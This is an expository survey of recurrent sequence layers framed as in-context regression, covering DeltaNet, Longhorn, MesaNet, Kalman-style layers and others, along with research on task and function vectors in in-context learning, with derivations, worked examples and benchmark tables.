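Researchers must infer the algorithm inside a trained softmax transformer from indirect evidence, such as outputs and probes. Several recurrent language-model layers use an update rule that their designers chose and published, so readers can check directly whether it includes a learning rate. Like linear attention, each of these layers keeps a matrix Φ (or an equivalent summary) as its state and applies it to a query q. They differ in how a new key k and value v change the state. DeltaNet has a learned number that is by definition a learning rate, while MesaNet, the 2025 redesign of the mesa-layer, has none. Other layers compute the size of the update at least partly from the keys.

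Researchers describe these layers as test-time regression, meaning that the layer fits a function from the keys seen so far to their values while the network runs. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (Tumma, Loo and Rus, 2026) lists three choices that define such a layer: the weight of each key-value pair, the kind of function, and the solver. All the layers in this section fit a linear function, so they differ only in the weights and the solver.

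### DeltaNet and its learned rate

DeltaNet looks only at the newest pair, whose loss is ½‖v − Φk‖². The gradient of this loss is −(v − Φk)kᵀ, so one gradient step with rate β is

Φ ← Φ + β(v − Φk)kᵀ.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber built DeltaNet around the delta rule, which dates from 1960, in 2021. Its trained weights compute a write strength β between 0 and 1 from each token. β acts as the learning rate, so training produces a function that sets the rate for each token instead of one rate for the whole sequence.

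The update leaves a fraction 1 − β‖k‖² of the error on the new pair. Modern versions scale every key to length 1, so β is the fraction of the error that the update removes. At β = 1 the layer stores the pair exactly, and β stays below the stability limit of 2. Unit keys also remove an ambiguity in the scale of β, since without them one could double all keys and queries and divide every β by four without changing any output.

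The attribution still depends on the choice of loss. Von Oswald and colleagues (2025) show that gated linear attention also takes gradient steps with rate β. Its update rule is Φ ← γΦ + βvkᵀ, where γ is a forget factor between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the token. The corresponding loss is −vᵀΦk plus a penalty on Φ. The gradient of this loss contains the value v instead of the prediction error, so the layer writes just as much when Φ already predicts v correctly.

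When DeltaNet corrects its error on the newest pair, it can make its predictions for older pairs worse. Suppose that, starting from zero weights, it stores the key (1, 1) with output 4 and then the key (2, 0) with output 2, each time using the step 1/‖k‖² that removes the whole error. The weights are (2, 2) after the first pair and (1, 2) after the second. The prediction for (1, 1) drops from 4 to 3, although the weights (1, 3) would fit both pairs. Each further pass through the two pairs would halve the remaining error, but a language model reads its context only once.

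### Longhorn's closed-form step

Longhorn, a recurrent layer from 2025, replaces the gradient step with a small optimisation problem. It looks for the state Φ that minimises

½β‖v − Φk‖² + ½‖Φ − Φ′‖²,

where Φ′ is the old state. Here β is the importance of fitting the new pair relative to staying close to the old state. (Longhorn learns a separate β for each entry of v, but one is enough to show how it works.) Setting the gradient to zero gives

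Φ = Φ′ + β(v − Φk)kᵀ.

This resembles DeltaNet's update, except that the error on the right is the one that remains afterwards. Multiplying both sides by k and subtracting from v shows how large it is:

v − Φk = (v − Φ′k)/(1 + β‖k‖²).

Substituting this into the update gives

Φ = Φ′ + [β/(1 + β‖k‖²)] (v − Φ′k)kᵀ.

The step size is β/(1 + β‖k‖²), which stays below 1/‖k‖² however large β is, so the update can't overshoot. The layer still learns β, but the step that a given β produces depends on the norm of the key.

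With β = 1, the step in the running example is 0.2 for the input (2, 0) and 0.5 for (0, 1), which gives the weights (0.8, 1.5), the same result as recursive least squares at λ = 1. The two methods give different results when a new key overlaps with earlier ones. For the pair (1, 1) with output 4, Longhorn takes a step of 1/3 and moves both weights by the same amount, to (1.37, 2.07). Recursive least squares reached (1.0, 2.0) because its matrix P takes the earlier inputs into account. Longhorn's formula is the recursive least-squares update with P replaced by βI at every token, which treats the earlier inputs as equally informative about all directions.

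As von Oswald and colleagues point out, Longhorn's code simplifies the update further by keeping only the diagonal of kkᵀ, which saves computation. It then updates each weight as if that weight alone produced the prediction. For the pair (1, 1), this raises the prediction from 2.3 to 4.2, past the correct value of 4, whereas the exact formula gives 3.43. The derivation's guarantee against overshooting therefore does not hold for the code.

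### A diagonal correction for curvature

Tumma and colleagues start from the full matrix P. They prove that a delta rule produces the exact ridge solution at every token if it writes along the recursive least-squares gain instead of βk. Multiplying the queries in linear attention by P, as the original mesa-layer does, gives the same output. However, both versions depend on the slow sequential recursion for P.

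Preconditioned DeltaNet therefore keeps only a running sum of the squared key entries, which approximates the diagonal of the data matrix. The layer makes smaller updates along coordinates where this sum is large. To support the approximation, Tumma and colleagues analyzed a trained DeltaNet with 340 million parameters. The eigenvalues of its data matrices correlated strongly with the diagonal entries, and the eigenvectors lay fairly close to the coordinate axes.

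With a diagonal approximation, correcting the query and correcting the written key no longer give the same output, and correcting the key worked better in the experiments. A theorem for random unit keys gives some support for this result. It shows that uncorrected DeltaNet eventually comes at least as close to exact least squares as uncorrected linear attention does.

The trained layer takes logarithms of the diagonal, subtracts a learned constant and compresses the result, rather than dividing by the diagonal directly. Every coordinate therefore gets a multiplier between 1/x and x for a fixed x. The learned β still multiplies the whole update. With unit keys and β of at most 1, choosing x ≤ 2 guarantees stability. At x = 1.5, the value in the paper's plots, the largest multiplier is at most 2.25 times the smallest. The correction can then reduce the condition number by a factor of at most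 2.25, so a condition number of 100 would stay above 44, and the layer would still be far from solving the regression problem exactly.

Tumma and colleagues added the correction to DeltaNet and two of its variants. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the old state by a forget factor γ before each update, and Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate forget factor for every key coordinate. They trained 340-million-parameter models on 15 billion tokens and 1-billion-parameter models on 50 billion. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other two columns show average accuracy in percent, and each arrow points from the base layer's result to the corrected layer's.

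| Base layer | WikiText perplexity | Commonsense reasoning | In-context retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet, 340M | 29.04 → 29.05 | 47.4 → 48.0 | 22.6 → 23.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 340M | 27.08 → 26.86 | 48.9 → 50.0 | 24.8 → 26.2 |
| Kimi Delta Attention, 340M | 26.18 → 25.98 | 49.1 → 49.9 | 25.9 → 26.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 1B | 18.05 → 18.01 | 55.4 → 56.4 | 33.9 → 35.0 |
| Kimi Delta Attention, 1B | 17.95 → 17.82 | 55.4 → 56.6 | 34.6 → 34.9 |

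The average accuracies improve by about one point, while perplexity hardly changes. Adding a forget factor to the 340M DeltaNet lowers perplexity by about 2 points, roughly ten times the largest effect of the correction. Some individual scores fall with the correction. For example, both corrected 1B models did worse than their base models on FDA, a retrieval benchmark. The correction also slows training by about 10%.

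### Gains from tracked uncertainty

In the Kalman filter, the size of an update depends on how uncertain the current estimate is. Shaj, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Linear Attention*, build a layer on this principle. In its simplest form, each channel stores an estimate m and its precision c, which is the inverse of its variance. Every token supplies a key k, a value v and a precision r for that value. The layer also learns two constants for the whole sequence: a decay a and a process noise p, which describes how much the hidden quantity drifts between tokens. The updates are

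c ← c/(a² + pc) + rk²

m ← am + (rk/c)(v − kam),

where the second line uses the new c. The ratio r/c takes the place of DeltaNet's β. Trained weights compute r from the token, but c depends on everything the channel has read before.

Process noise keeps the gain from shrinking to zero over a long sequence. Suppose a, k, r and the initial value of c are all 1. Without process noise, the gain shrinks towards zero, as in recursive least squares. With p = 0.5, the first three gains are 0.60, 0.52 and 0.51, and the gain settles at 0.5.

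Shaj and colleagues tested this part of the design by setting p to zero in small models trained on synthetic tasks. Accuracy fell by 14.9 points when the task was to copy selected tokens and by 12.1 points when it was to compress a sequence into a single state. Accuracy on memorisation and exact recall hardly changed. A gain that only shrinks therefore lowers accuracy on some tasks, even though it would be optimal for a regression problem whose answer never changes.

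The language results are weaker. At 180 million parameters, Kalman Linear Attention averaged 42.8% on eight benchmarks, compared with 41.9% for Gated DeltaNet and 42.2% for a softmax transformer. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 22.4% and the transformer 28.8%. At 45 million parameters it led the transformer by 2.9 points on average, but only because it scored 63.0% to the transformer's 37.4% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The transformer averaged slightly higher on the other seven benchmarks. A hybrid that replaced only the last attention layer of the 180M transformer with Kalman Linear Attention averaged 45.0%.

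Because the layer tracks one precision per coordinate, it ignores overlaps between keys that involve several coordinates. Morrill and Zemel (2026), in *DeltaNet-PC*, keep the full matrix instead. Their starting point is predictive coding, an alternative to backpropagation that trains networks with local updates that reduce prediction errors. They treat the change Δ in the memory as an unknown to infer at each token, and choose the Δ that minimises

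½‖e − Δk‖² + ½Tr(ΔCΔᵀ) + ½λ‖Δ‖².

Here e = v − Φk is the error on the new pair, and C is the sum of kkᵀ over the earlier keys. The first term asks the memory to store the new pair, the second penalises changes to what earlier keys retrieve, and the third is a ridge penalty. With P = (C + λI)⁻¹, the solution is

Δ = e(Pk)ᵀ/(1 + kᵀPk),

which is recursive least squares again. Morrill and Zemel present the scalar factor 1/(1 + kᵀPk) as the write strength that DeltaNet has to learn. Its effect is easiest to see from what remains afterwards: the factor is the fraction of the error left on the new pair. For a DeltaNet layer with unit keys, that fraction is 1 − β. An unfamiliar key makes kᵀPk large, so the factor is small and the memory absorbs almost the entire error, which corresponds to a β close to 1.

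DeltaNet-PC recalled sequences perfectly when their length did not exceed the dimension of the memory. With 512 items in a 256-dimensional memory, its recall degraded gradually. Morrill and Zemel aim to reduce the memory needed for training and claim no advantage in accuracy over networks trained by backpropagation. These results show that a computed write strength is sufficient for recall tasks, but they do not include tests in a language model.

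### Solving the whole problem for every query

MesaNet stores the ingredients of the regression problem and solves it when a query arrives. Each head keeps two running matrices:

G ← γG + βvkᵀ

H ← γH + βkkᵀ.

MesaNet's output is G(H + Λ)⁻¹q, where Λ is a learned diagonal penalty that stays the same throughout the sequence. If γ and β are 1 and Λ = λI, this is the output of the original mesa-layer. That layer's recursion includes the penalty only at the start, so a forget factor would shrink it along with the old examples. At γ = 0.9, less than 0.003% of it would remain after 100 tokens. MesaNet avoids this by adding the full Λ at every solve.

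The layer uses conjugate gradient to find (H + Λ)⁻¹q without inverting a matrix. The main operation is multiplying H by a vector. Linear attention can do this, as it does for the Neumann series, so existing parallel code can process many positions at once. With zero iterations and the query left unchanged, the layer would reduce to gated linear attention.

The step lengths that conjugate gradient computes depend on the query as well as the examples. In the running example with Λ = I, the matrix H + Λ is diag(5, 2). For the query (1, 1), a solver that starts from zero takes a step of length 0.286, which gives a prediction of 2.0, and then one of length 0.350, which gives the ridge prediction of 2.3. For the query (1, 0), one step of length 0.2 is enough. (MesaNet in fact starts from the query divided by the diagonal of H + Λ, which in this small example is already the answer.)

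MesaNet also uses trained weights to compute a β between 0 and 1 from each token, but its β sets how much an example counts in the loss. It multiplies both vkᵀ and kkᵀ, so halving every β has the same effect as doubling the penalty. With Λ = 0.01·I, halving every β changes the prediction in the running example only from 3.97 to 3.94. In DeltaNet, halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 on the same two pairs halves the prediction, from 1.4 to 0.7.

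Von Oswald and colleagues recast MesaNet as a second-order online learner in an appendix, and the reason follows from the two matrices. Let Φ′ be the solution at the previous token and Φ the new one. Rewriting G in terms of Φ′ gives

Φ = Φ′ + [β(v − Φ′k)kᵀ − (1 − γ)Φ′Λ] (H + Λ)⁻¹.

The bracketed expression is the negative gradient of the new cumulative loss at the old solution, and H + Λ is the curvature of that loss. The update is therefore a full Newton step with η = 1. Changing β does not simply rescale the update, because β appears in both the gradient and the curvature. The 1 − γ term appears because the old examples lose weight while the penalty does not.

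The forget factor acts partly as a learning rate. If every key equals 1 and the penalty is negligible, H approaches β/(1 − γ), so each new value moves the estimate by a fraction 1 − γ of the error, whatever the constant β is. With γ = 0.9, the head would eventually behave like DeltaNet with a learning rate of 0.1. Fitting the delta rule to its outputs would recover this rate, even though the layer solves a least-squares problem at every token.

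*Gated KalmaNet* (Peng, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two matrices without β, but sets the penalty to λ = a‖H‖, where a is a constant and ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. This keeps the condition number of H + λI at or below (a + 1)/a, which is 11 at a = 0.1, but it also leaves a bias in the solution that more data cannot remove. In the running example, the prediction at a = 0.1 is 3.03, however many times both pairs are repeated. If the penalty were fixed at its initial value of 0.41, repeating the pairs would raise the prediction towards 4.

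Gated KalmaNet solves its equations by Chebyshev iteration, a form of gradient descent with momentum whose step sizes follow from bounds on the eigenvalues. These step sizes are used to compute (H + λI)⁻¹q and do not determine how strongly a new pair influences the fitted map.

In the table, e is the error v − Φk before the update, except in the row for Kalman Linear Attention, where e is v − kam. The first five formulas give the new state, and the last two give the map that the layer applies to its query.

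| Layer | Update or fitted map | What sets the size of an update | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | Φ + βekᵀ | β | Learned function of the token |
| Longhorn | Φ + [β/(1 + β‖k‖²)]ekᵀ | β and the norm of the key | Learned β, computed step |
| Preconditioned DeltaNet | Φ + βe(Bk)ᵀ | β and the diagonal matrix B | Learned β; B computed from the keys with some learned constants |
| Kalman Linear Attention | am + (rk/c)e, for each channel | r/c | Learned r; c computed from the sequence |
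| DeltaNet-PC | Φ + e(Pk)ᵀ/(1 + kᵀPk) | P | Computed from the keys and a ridge penalty |
| Gated KalmaNet | G(H + λI)⁻¹ with λ = a‖H‖ | No step size | Penalty computed from the keys, learned forget factor |
| MesaNet | G(H + Λ)⁻¹ | No step size | Learned penalty, forget factor and example weights |

### MesaNet at a billion parameters

Von Oswald and colleagues compared MesaNet with other recurrent models and a transformer at 1 billion parameters. They trained every model on the same 50 billion tokens in the same order, in sequences of 2,048 tokens, and the architectures differed only in the sequence layer. They tuned the training learning rate separately for each model, which makes the comparison fairer than using one rate for all.

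Gated DeltaNet is the most informative baseline because it has a forget factor and a write strength, like MesaNet, but takes one gradient step per token. On WikiText, the perplexity was 11.73 for DeltaNet, 11.58 for Gated DeltaNet and 11.49 for MesaNet. Perplexity was less than 1% lower with MesaNet's exact solve than with Gated DeltaNet. The next table gives accuracies in percent on other tasks. "Global" reasoning benchmarks are those on which transformers improve when they can attend to more of the text.

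| Model | Global reasoning | In-context recall | Word scrambling, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 43.9 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 44.8 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| MesaNet | 45.0 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Transformer limited to the last 1,024 tokens | 45.7 | 40.8 | 6.7 |
| Transformer | 45.5 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

MesaNet gains most on recall and on word scrambling, where the prompt demonstrates how to restore scrambled words. It still falls far short of the full transformer on recall. It also does worse at translation from 50 examples, scoring 3.8 BLEU points against the transformer's 5.9 for the models with about 400 million parameters.

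MesaNet matched the transformer's perplexity on average, but not at every position. Most recurrent models predicted better than the transformer over roughly the first 64 tokens. MesaNet kept this advantage beyond 512 tokens and then fell behind.

The original mesa-layer solves the regression problem exactly but was trained without forget gates. At 400 million parameters, its perplexity was about 3.2 points (23%) worse, which von Oswald and colleagues attribute to the missing gates. It also trained about ten times slower. In these language models, forget gates mattered much more than replacing gradient steps with an exact solution.

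### The cost of solving exactly

MesaNet used 30 conjugate-gradient steps per query in the main comparison. Von Oswald and colleagues then let the solver stop as soon as its error fell to one ten-thousandth of the initial error. This cut the average to about 9 steps with no visible loss in prediction quality. Giving every head the same smaller number of steps worked less well, especially late in the sequence.

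The condition numbers explain the difference. In almost every layer, one or two heads had large condition numbers that grew with the sequence, while the others had low and stable ones. The heads with large condition numbers often had a forget factor near 1, which lets H keep growing along common key directions while the penalty stays fixed. With a lower forget factor, the head's memory is limited, so H stops growing.

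Each solver step takes about as much arithmetic as reading the output of a linear attention layer. MesaNet still trained at a competitive speed on current hardware, and its second matrix increased total memory use by less than 1%. But at 340 million parameters, Tumma and colleagues found that Gated DeltaNet with their diagonal correction trained more than 20% faster than MesaNet.

The papers disagree about numerical stability. Von Oswald and colleagues call their solver stable because it works however strongly the layer forgets. Peng and colleagues object that this ignores rounding errors in the 16-bit number format common in training. The format's relative precision is about 0.007, and they read condition numbers of up to 500 from the MesaNet results. Multiplying the two gives a worst-case error 3.5 times the size of the answer. Peng and colleagues also report that the public MesaNet code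 produced invalid numbers in several of their training attempts. In a five-layer test network, the gradients from conjugate gradient differed from the exact gradients by nearly 100%, while those from Chebyshev iteration eventually agreed to about one part in a million. A solver that is exact in theory can therefore be inaccurate in low precision, although MesaNet did train successfully at 1 billion parameters.

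Peng and colleagues trained language models with 2.8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Gated KalmaNet averaged 58.9% on ten short tasks, compared with 57.0% for Gated DeltaNet and 63.9% for a transformer. On FDA, which requires extracting facts from documents, the scores were 12.9%, 8.3% and 58.5%, in the same order. After further training on long documents, Gated KalmaNet did at least 10% better, in relative terms, than the other recurrent models at answering questions from long texts and from retrieved documents. On synthetic recall, it was competitive only up to 4,000 tokens. None of the models they compared did much better than chance on the test closest to in-context learning, which put many worked examples in the prompt.

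## Task vectors: compressing the examples into one hidden state

A softmax transformer can attend to every earlier token, so unlike the recurrent layers of the previous section, it does not have to compress the examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that large language models compress them anyway, at least on simple tasks. Taking a single hidden state from a run with examples and inserting it into a run without them is often enough to make the model perform the task. They call this hidden state a task vector.

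Their account has two parts. The early layers compute a vector θ from the set of examples S, and the later layers apply it to the query x:

prediction = f(x; θ), with θ = A(S).

A is the learning procedure and f is the rest of the network. In linear regression, for example, θ would be the weight vector and f(x; θ) the product θ·x. On this account, θ does not depend on the query, and f does not access the examples directly. Neither is guaranteed, because attention gives every layer access to both the query and the examples.

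### Extraction and insertion

One of the prompts reads "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", and the right answer is "Yellow". The model's prediction comes from the last arrow, so Hendel and colleagues look for the task vector there. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Replace the query with a dummy, such as "Plum", run the model, and save the hidden state at the last arrow after layer L. This is θ.
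2. Start a new run that contains only "Corn →", with no examples.
3. At layer L, overwrite the hidden state at the arrow with θ and let the remaining layers finish.

θ contains nothing about corn because the first run used a dummy query. In the second run, the later layers get that word by attending to the "corn" token. They cannot attend to the examples, which are not in the second run's prompt. (Blocking attention to the query in the first run would make the dummy unnecessary, but this worked poorly.)

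Hendel and colleagues chose the layer L by measuring accuracy on separate development data. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer, at a similar depth in models of different sizes. This makes sense if the arrow's hidden state does not yet encode the task in the early layers and already encodes an answer for "plum" in the late ones.

They tested 18 tasks with one-token answers on seven models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The inserted vector kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting, while the models reached only 10–20% without examples or a vector. The table shows some of the LLaMA 13B accuracies in percent.

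| Task | No examples | Task vector | Ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter of the alphabet | 31 | 100 | 94 |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 5 | 34 | 50 |
| Last item of a list | 7 | 70 | 92 |
| Country to capital | 17 | 84 | 86 |
| Present to past tense | 1 | 100 | 98 |
| French to English | 25 | 54 | 72 |
| Average of all 18 tasks | 15 | 79 | 87 |

These results show that the vector is sufficient for many tasks, but not that the model relies on it when the examples are present. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of one task and inserted the vector of another. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers could still attend to the examples in these runs, but mostly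 did not use them.

A task vector in LLaMA 13B has 5,120 numbers, enough to encode much more than which task it represents. To see what else affects the vector, Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, each with different examples and a different dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks, so the choice of examples and dummy query affected them less than the task did.

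### Function vectors

In the same year, Todd and colleagues described a similar object, the function vector. Rather than taking the whole hidden state at one layer, they used causal mediation to find the attention heads that carry the task. This method changes the output of one component at a time and measures the effect on the prediction. A typical test copies a head's output from a run with correct examples into a run with scrambled ones and checks whether the right answer becomes more likely. The function vector combines the outputs of the heads with the largest effects.

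Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, identify the heads in this way and add up their outputs at the last token of a single prompt, whereas earlier work averaged over many prompts. They then add the resulting vector v to the hidden state h in a run without examples:

h ← h + αv.

A task vector overwrites the hidden state, while a function vector is added to it and so needs a scale α. Wang and colleagues try several layers and values of α and keep the combination with the highest accuracy. α multiplies an update, as a step size does, but it is part of the experimenter's intervention, and the network contains no such number in an ordinary run with examples.

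### If the vector is an average

Neither extraction method reveals how the vector came from the examples, but two simple possibilities are easy to work out. In the first, each example i contributes a vector zᵢ, and the task vector is the average of these contributions. Adding the n-th example then changes it by

θₙ = θₙ₋₁ + (1/n)(zₙ − θₙ₋₁).

The tenth example moves the vector a tenth of the way towards its own contribution, and the hundredth moves it a hundredth of the way. Each update is a gradient step on ½‖zₙ − θ‖² with a decaying learning rate of 1/n, which depends only on the number of examples. But any move towards a target is a gradient step on the squared distance to it, so the formula alone is not evidence of an optimiser.

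In the running regression example, the two pairs have yᵢxᵢ equal to (4, 0) and (0, 3). Their average is (2, 1.5), which predicts 3.5 for the query (1, 1). This is the averaging baseline of Garg and colleagues, and it equals one gradient step from zero with η = 1/2. The correct prediction is 4, so this kind of average stores useful information but does not solve the regression problem.

Softmax attention computes weighted averages, so the newest example need not count for 1/n. If the other scores stay the same, the newest example's share of the attention replaces 1/n. With ten examples and equal scores, that share is 10%. If the newest example's score is ln 3 (about 1.1) higher than the others, its share is 3/12, or 25%. The network thus computes the rate for each example from the prompt.

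### How examples add up in a function vector

Wang and colleagues tested whether function vectors combine examples in this additive way. To isolate one example's contribution, they let the last token attend only to that example and the query, and extracted a function vector from that run. They then used least squares to fit the full function vector as a weighted sum of the single-example vectors, with the same weights for every prompt in a batch.

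The fit was close, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 and an average R² (the fraction of the variation that the sum explains) of at least 0.875. Replacing the original vectors with the reconstructed ones preserved most of the effect on accuracy. Part of this result follows from the design of attention, since every head outputs a weighted sum, but the experiment also shows that one weight per position works across many prompts and that the sum still makes the model perform the task.

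The weights do depend on the content when some examples are ambiguous, such as those that fit both "change the capitalisation" and "copy the input". Wang and colleagues built prompts in which about two thirds of the examples were ambiguous. In one task with ten examples, the three unambiguous ones received 61% of the attention. When Wang and colleagues prevented the examples from attending to one another, this share fell to 32%, close to the 30% that equal weights would give. The exchange of information between examples therefore strengthened the preference for unambiguous ones considerably in this task, but it is not the source of that preference. On ambiguous prompts, the heads generally gave unambiguous examples more attention even without the exchange, and this preference disappeared when Wang and colleagues gave the ambiguous examples the keys of unambiguous ones.

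They also separated two ways this exchange between examples could improve the function vector. It could change where the heads attend, through the queries and keys, or what they collect, through the values. Changing where the heads attend helped more, and more consistently, while changing the values helped in some cases and hurt in others.

In the language models, the weight of an example depends mainly on how well it identifies the task, whereas in the gradient step of a linear attention layer it depends on the overlap between the example's input and the query. Wang and colleagues point out that the regression theory deals with continuous tasks, while their own tasks are discrete mappings between words. The two findings therefore do not contradict each other, but a result about regression may not carry over to word tasks.

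### If the vector selects a known task

The preference for unambiguous examples is what one would expect if the model were choosing among tasks that it already knows. Suppose that training contained only two regression tasks, equally common: task A with weights (1, 3) and task B with weights (1, 1). The outputs have Gaussian noise with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, an example (x, y) adds

[(y − w_B·x)² − (y − w_A·x)²] / (2σ²)

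to the log-odds of A over B, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This is the difference between the log-likelihoods of the two tasks. The next table follows the running example and then repeats its second pair. The best prediction for the query (1, 1) is 4 under task A and 2 under task B, and the model predicts their average, weighted by probability.

| New example | Probability of A, σ² = 1 | Prediction | Probability of A, σ² = 4 | Prediction |
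|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| (2, 0) with output 2 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| (0, 1) with output 3 | 0.88 | 3.76 | 0.62 | 3.24 |
| (0, 1) with output 3 | 0.98 | 3.96 | 0.73 | 3.46 |

Both tasks predict 2 for the first example, so it doesn't change the log-odds. The second example adds 2 to the log-odds when σ² = 1 and 0.5 when σ² = 4. Evidence is scaled by 1/σ², which is a property of the training tasks, so the scale is not a free parameter for a well-trained model.

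The two possibilities would behave differently if the task changed partway through the prompt. Suppose ten clear examples of A precede twelve clear examples of B, and each adds 2 to the log-odds of its own task. An average would then be about 55% B, while a Bayesian selector would assign B a probability of 98%.

### Mixtures of known tasks in trained models

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) looked for this kind of selection inside small transformers they trained from scratch. They used rolls of biased dice, sequences from Markov chains (in which each token depends on the one before), and noisy linear regression in six dimensions. In their first experiments, each kind of data had only three tasks, such as three particular dice. The regression noise had a variance of 0.25, so a difference of 1 in squared error should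 add 2 to the log-odds.

A task vector here is the average hidden state for one task after a long context, minus the average over all tasks. With less context, the hidden state should be a mixture of the three task vectors, plus terms for the position and the current token. If the model selects among tasks by Bayes' rule, the mixture weights should equal the probabilities of the tasks given the context. In most layers, the mixture explained nearly all the variation in the hidden states, and its weights closely followed the true probabilities as the context grew. The fit was worst in the last two layers for Markov chains, where R² levelled off at 0.60 and 0.52.

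To test whether the model uses these weights, Yan and colleagues replaced them with random ones and compared the output with the prediction for the new mixture. For dice and Markov chains, they measured the gap with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree. It fell from 0.11 in unmodified runs to 0.03 for dice, and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. In regression, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1, a clear effect that still left a sizeable gap. Assigning the vectors to the wrong tasks did not steer the Markov-chain model correctly.

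The account holds only if the context can be summarized compactly. Yan and colleagues also trained a transformer on sequences containing a hidden string of balanced brackets. At positions where a bracket had to match one much earlier, the task and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in the hidden state. The network encoded the whole string of brackets seen so far, which a single vector per task could not describe.

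### Tasks outside the training set

A model that only selects among known tasks can solve a new one only by mixing the old ones. Yan and colleagues therefore trained models on three main tasks, which supplied 90% of the sequences, and a varying number of minor tasks, which shared the rest. Models trained with few minor tasks treated a new task as a mixture of the main ones. When there were many minor tasks and enough training, the models' predictions came closer to those based on statistics of the context itself. For regression, the relevant statistic is the ridge solution.

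This second ability uses other directions in the hidden state, nearly at right angles to the main task vectors. Yan and colleagues suppressed each set of directions in turn and measured how much of the benefit of context disappeared. The table gives this loss as a percentage. Values above 100 mean that the model did worse than it would have without context.

| Data | Suppressed directions | Loss on main tasks | Loss on new tasks |
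|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Task vectors | 211 | 12 |
| Dice | Other directions | 4 | 96 |
| Markov chains | Task vectors | 132 | 13 |
| Markov chains | Other directions | 2 | 100 |
| Regression | Task vectors | 84 | −1 |
| Regression | Other directions | 3 | 85 |

Yan and colleagues chose the "other directions" by searching for those that matter most on the minor tasks, so some damage to new tasks was expected. The striking result is that performance on the main tasks hardly fell. Suppressing the same number of random directions worsened performance by only 2–3%. The experiment convincingly separates the two abilities, but it does not show how the network computes the ridge solution for a new task, and the researchers say they have no mechanistic account of this.

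The evidence from pretrained language models is weaker because it involves no interventions. In 12 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, prompts for familiar word tasks moved towards the vector of the right task as examples accumulated. Unnatural variants of the same tasks mostly stayed at right angles to these vectors, except in Gemma-3-4B. In another test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read up to 128 statements by one of three invented personas, and the weight of the right persona rose from one third to 0.95. If these weights are probabilities, each statement added about 0.03 to the log-odds on average. The true probabilities are unknown, so there is no way to check whether this rate is correct.

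### Emergence in small regression models

Task vectors do not form in every transformer that learns in context. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on linear regression and two other synthetic tasks. Their main regression model had three layers and took six-dimensional inputs. Inserting a task vector into it, using a version of Hendel and colleagues' method, gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random prediction. Ordinary prompting gave a somewhat lower error than the task vector.

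The vector appeared at the output of the second layer, in the tokens that hold the outputs yᵢ. In one attention head of that layer, each of these tokens attended to itself and to the previous output token. An online method would produce this pattern, since it combines an old estimate with a new example. The attention map does not show which rule the network uses to combine them, so it does not reveal a learning rate.

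Whether a task vector formed also depended on the prompt's layout. Yang and colleagues found one only when each output directly followed its input and the prompt began with a special token. When they put an arrow token between input and output, as in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, they found no task vector. They suggest that a pretrained language model uses the arrow because it has a meaning, whereas for a model trained from scratch it is only a placeholder.

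Deeper models had weaker task vectors. In a model with eight layers, inserting the vector gave predictions hardly better than guessing, although the model predicted well from ordinary prompts. Yang and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that a deeper network may approximate the least-squares solution directly for each query and so rely less on a stored summary. This would fit Akyürek and colleagues' finding that larger models come closer to least squares.

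Yang and colleagues also produced a strong vector deliberately, by adding a second term to the training loss. This term trains the model to predict the output for a new query from the hidden state of a chosen layer alone. An inserted vector then worked nearly as well as ordinary prompting, if the chosen layer was not among the first. Ordinary in-context performance stayed about the same, and improved on some unfamiliar prompts. A task vector is therefore one way to organise in-context learning, which only some training conditions favour.

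### A single representative example

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector acts as one extra example, which is a linear combination of the original ones. They derive this from linear transformers trained on regression prompts in which an empty token, standing for the arrow, separates each input from its output. At certain solutions of the training problem, the first layer joins each input with its output and also writes a weighted sum of all examples into the arrow tokens:

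x_θ = Σ βᵢxᵢ, y_θ = Σ βᵢyᵢ.

When the task is linear and there is no noise, this sum is also a correct example. In the running case, equal weights of ½ give the input (1, 0.5) and the output 2.5, which agrees with the true weights (1, 3). But one example cannot determine two weights. The smallest weight vector that fits it is (2, 1), so the prediction for the query (1, 1) is 3 instead of 4.

The limitation is more serious when the outputs are vectors. From one example, a single layer can only estimate a rank-one matrix of the form W = y_θx_θᵀ, which sends every input to a multiple of the same vector and so cannot swap two different things. For example, the task might be to turn "a", written as (1, 0), into "A", written as (0, 1), and vice versa. Averaging the two examples gives the input (½, ½) and the output (½, ½). The resulting matrix sends "a" to equal amounts of "a" and "A", so the output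 indicates the letter but not its case.

In general, a rank-one matrix W can swap two vectors x and y only if they are equal or opposite. If W sends x to y and y to x, then x and y must be multiples of the same vector, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice then gives x = c²x, so c is 1 or −1.

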